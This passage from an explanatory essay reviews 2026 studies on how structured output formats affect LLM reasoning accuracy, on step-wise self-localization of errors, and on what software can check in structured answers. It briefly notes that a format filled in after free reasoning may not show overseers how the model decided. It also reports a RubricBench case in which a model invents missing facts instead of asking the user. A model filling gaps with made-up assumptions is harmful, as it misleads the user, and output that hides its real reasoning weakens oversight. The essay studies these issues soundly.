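Later tests suggest that asking for a format still lowers accuracy for some models but no longer does for others. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested four formats on ten models. All six open-weight models lost accuracy on average, by 1 to 7 points, from just being asked to use a format. Software that forces valid output added comparatively little to the loss. Three of the four commercial models gained a point or two on average.

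*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) used a form with fields for the model's understanding of the problem, the known values, the approach, each step with a check, and the final answer. This form is closer to a structured reasoning format than bare JSON is.

| Accuracy on hard competition maths | Free reasoning | Same content, in prose | Same content, in the JSON form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89% | 89% | 89% |
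| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89% | 81% | 53% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62% | 54% | 34% |

Haiku's score fell so much largely because it hit the length limit before finishing. GPT-4o-mini did just as badly with a limit four times as long, so for that model, filling in the form itself seems to have interfered with the maths. Fan's explanation is that a model can fill in the form and solve the problem at once only if it has ability to spare. Opus 4.7, a stronger model, also fell from 96% to 91% on harder competition problems, but the difference was only seven problems out of 133.

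Haiku 4.5 was also one of the commercial models whose performance didn't drop in the tests by Lee and colleagues, which included competition maths in JSON. A heavy form and a tight length limit may explain the difference. Fan also cites a study that found no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios. A company therefore can't rely on a general figure for a format's effect on performance and would have to measure it with its own form, model and tasks.

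Fan agrees with Lee and colleagues that the remedy is to let the model reason freely before it fills in the form. In Fan's tests, this recovered about 80% of the lost accuracy for Haiku and 87% for GPT-4o-mini. *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) proposes doing both in one response, with the model reasoning freely until it produces a trigger that switches on the format.

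A model that reasons first and fills in the matrix later will usually have chosen its answer before it writes the first cell. This order is best for accuracy, but it also makes the matrix least likely to record how the model decided. The overseer could ask for the free reasoning too, but that adds to the reading, and some developers show users only a summary of it.

### Models that look for their own mistakes

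Structure may still help if the reader is the model itself. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (February 2026), Samanta, Magesh and colleagues imposed a very simple structure. The model produced its reasoning one step at a time, instructed to state a single observation, calculation or deduction, and a marker closed each step.

The researchers tested eight models with 3 to 120 billion parameters on competition maths, arithmetic word problems, common-sense questions and graduate-level science. When a model's answer was wrong, they told it so and asked it to find the first faulty step. The system then deleted that step and everything after it, and the model continued from there. For comparison, they also had the same models quote the faulty passage from an ordinary chain of thought.

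When reasoning was split into separate steps, the models cut it back far enough to remove the first error in 60–80% of cases, compared with 30–45% for ordinary text. This mattered because a model was two to four times as likely to reach the right answer when it restarted from error-free reasoning.

Those percentages slightly overstate how well the models locate errors, because cutting too early also counts as a success. A model that always picked its first step would score 100%. The larger models mostly didn't do that, since their choices clustered around the location that three stronger models had picked. Those picks stood in for the true location because nobody had marked the errors by hand, and the three models agreed on the exact step only 51% of the time.

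The larger difficulty is that a working model has nobody to tell it that its answer is wrong. Samanta and colleagues therefore had the models check their own answers, either once or nine times with different rules for combining the verdicts:

| When the model tries again | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Share of right answers it spoiled | Share of wrong answers it fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single check finds a fault | 68% | 33% | 10.9% | 6.2% |
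| Any of nine checks finds a fault | 95% | 69% | 21.4% | 8.1% |
| Most of the nine find a fault | 70% | 30% | 12.7% | 6.3% |
| All nine find a fault | 35% | 5% | 6.0% | 3.5% |

The voting rules mostly changed how readily the model objected, like Formats X and Y in the earlier example. With a single check, corrections would outnumber new mistakes only if the model started out wrong nearly two thirds of the time. The researchers got a net benefit by having the system return to the original answer if the model never accepted a revision, or flagged a possible error but couldn't find it.

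Separate steps therefore helped these models locate errors much more than they helped them detect whether an error existed. People using the same layout might benefit in the same way, but Samanta and colleagues didn't test that, and their models were much weaker than the strongest now available.

### What software can check and what it can't

The benefits of structure are more certain for software than for people. A program can't do much with the freezer model's paragraph, but it can add up the columns of a matrix and compare the result with the conclusion. It can run one of Senatorov and colleagues' graphs and get the arithmetic right every time. If the model links its claim about the door to an entry in a digital log, a program can look up the entry, find that it records the door opening, and flag the row. It could do this for thousands of answers, and the manager would only have to read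 the flags. The usual objection that people find a format cluttered or dull would then matter much less.

No experiment here compares how well software and people find the same errors, though, and a program can only test what the form contains. Wang and colleagues found that a wrong answer can come with a well-formed graph. In Senatorov and colleagues' altered maths problems, 72–87% of the failures came from wrong operations or formulas. A computer will run a valid graph of the wrong calculation without reporting an error, and BARD had the same limitation.

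*RubricBench* includes a case of this kind, in which a user asks what the savings will be on "120000 for 30 year". The user doesn't give an interest rate or explain what the 120,000 refers to, but the model fills in the missing facts and calculates a figure. The response passes a checklist written by a model because the calculation is in order, but fails one written by a person because it relies on invented assumptions instead of asking what the user meant.

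Someone still has to notice that kind of fault. In the freezer example, software could confirm every reading in the matrix, but the manager would have to ask whether the list of causes is complete and whether the door sensor works. She may also know things that aren't in any log, such as who worked the late shift and whether they usually remember to shut the door.
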